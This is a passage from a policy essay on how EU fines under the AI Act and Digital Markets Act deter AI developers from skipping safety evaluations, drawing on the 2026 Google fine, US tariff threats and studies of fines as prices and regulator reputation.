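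Developers might respond to heavy penalties by leaving. At a 45% margin, a market worth 25% of revenue brings a company of Anthropic's size about $6 billion a year in profit, so even $14 million per model in mistaken fines wouldn't drive it out of Europe. Small countries face a greater risk that developers will leave. If a country that provides 2% of revenue copied Europe's cap on fines, which is a percentage of worldwide turnover, one maximum fine would cost more than three years of profit there.

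Developers are more likely to withhold particular products than to leave a market. In 2024, Meta kept a new model that handles images and text out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Google says that complying with the DMA forces it to remove live hotel and flight prices that Europeans like, according to The Indian Express' *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine*. Google has an interest in blaming the law, but users also lose out when a company changes a product to avoid a penalty.

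### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it penalises. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where teachers had to wait when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, then about $3, whenever a parent was more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres almost doubled over the next few weeks, while they changed little at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 more weeks, late arrivals stayed at the higher rate.

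Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that before the fine, parents saw the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and afterward they saw it as something they could buy. Parents may also have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

The second explanation fits AI developers better, because a company doesn't feel guilty towards a regulator but may keep a safety promise for fear of an unknown reaction from officials, customers or staff. A known penalty of $1 million removes some of that fear by showing the company that the fine is small. Critics of the EU's fines on technology companies make a similar complaint. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared the DMA fine on Google to a fare-dodging fine that costs less than the ticket, according to Keating in *EU issues rash of competition fines against US tech giants*.

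The study covered parents who knew the teachers personally and faced a charge of $3, so it doesn't show that a fine worth months of profit would encourage breaches. It is a better argument against the fixed penalties in California and New York than against the European ceiling, and it suggests that starting with low fines and raising them later could do lasting damage.

### The political price of the Google fine

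The Commission must also consider what fining an American company will cost Europe. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions on app developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The maximum was 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. An EU official put the €890 million at 0.22% of Google's yearly revenue, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*. The fine was among the smallest the EU has imposed on Google, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*. Earlier fines reached €4.1 billion.

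Despite this restraint, President Trump announced an investigation the next day under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows the US to impose tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Mason, *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had already called the decision a "real risk" to the stability of transatlantic trade (Geo News, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026).

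Four months later, Trump had apparently not carried out the threat. By mid-August his officials had not formally opened the investigation but said they would soon, according to Insider.gr's *Η νέα στρατηγική των Βρυξελλών απέναντι στις απειλές για δασμούς*. On 25 November the United States proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, but it based them on excess manufacturing capacity, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). On 28 November Townhall's opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to open the investigation.

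Even an empty tariff threat can influence a regulator, because so much trade is at stake. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, according to Eurostat. One extra percentage point of tariff on that trade would cost about €5.3 billion a year, six times the Google fine, although American importers would pay part of it. Tariff threats have affected the Commission's handling of American companies and divided its officials, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's top competition official, denied that the pressure stops the Commission from opening investigations.

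The US Justice Department also went to court in September, applying to support X, Elon Musk's social network, in its challenge to a €120 million EU fine, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Commission said it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine. An AI developer appealing a European fine could hope for the same support.

If the Commission used 0.22% of turnover as its guide for AI fines, a company of Anthropic's size would face a fine of about $117 million. After accounting for appeals, delay and the chance of escaping a fine, the expected sanction is about $2.5 million, against a gain of $140 million from skipping safety. Raising the AI Act's ceiling would not change this if the Commission kept its fines at 0.22%, far below the current ceiling.

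### Early fines or dialogue first

Before the Commission's powers over model providers began in August, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on using penalties where appropriate, according to Soares. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI added that officials shouldn't ignore biological risks or loss of control just because no accident has yet served as a warning. A Commission official said the AI Office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

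The Commission has some evidence for its approach. Google had begun testing changes to its search results before the July decision, and the Commission called them substantial progress. Alexandre de Streel of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, told Politico that the DMA is meant to change behaviour, and that the size of a fine is a poor guide to whether the law works.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, follows the same pattern. The Commission has reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised to make illegal content easier to report. Critics call the Commission hesitant, and it replies that its decisions have to survive in court.

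Dialogue works when a breach is ongoing and the company can end it, as Google can by changing its search page. But a developer that agrees to run a skipped test three months after launch still keeps what it gained by launching without the test. When regulators respond to every first breach with dialogue, a developer can plan to skip each test until a regulator contacts it.

Evidence from the American pulp and paper industry supports early fines. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. But mills must measure and report their own discharges, so their regulators detect breaches much more easily than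 the AI Office could detect a weakened test.

An early AI fine could raise the expected sanction even if it were small and didn't concern the most dangerous breach. The Commission could fine a provider that ignored several letters about a missing document, since the breach would be easy to prove and unlikely to be an honest mistake. If that fine led other developers to raise their estimate of q from 5% to 10%, their expected sanction for a weakened evaluation would double with no change in the law. But the effect would fade if they later learned that the AI Office still couldn't detect a weakened evaluation.
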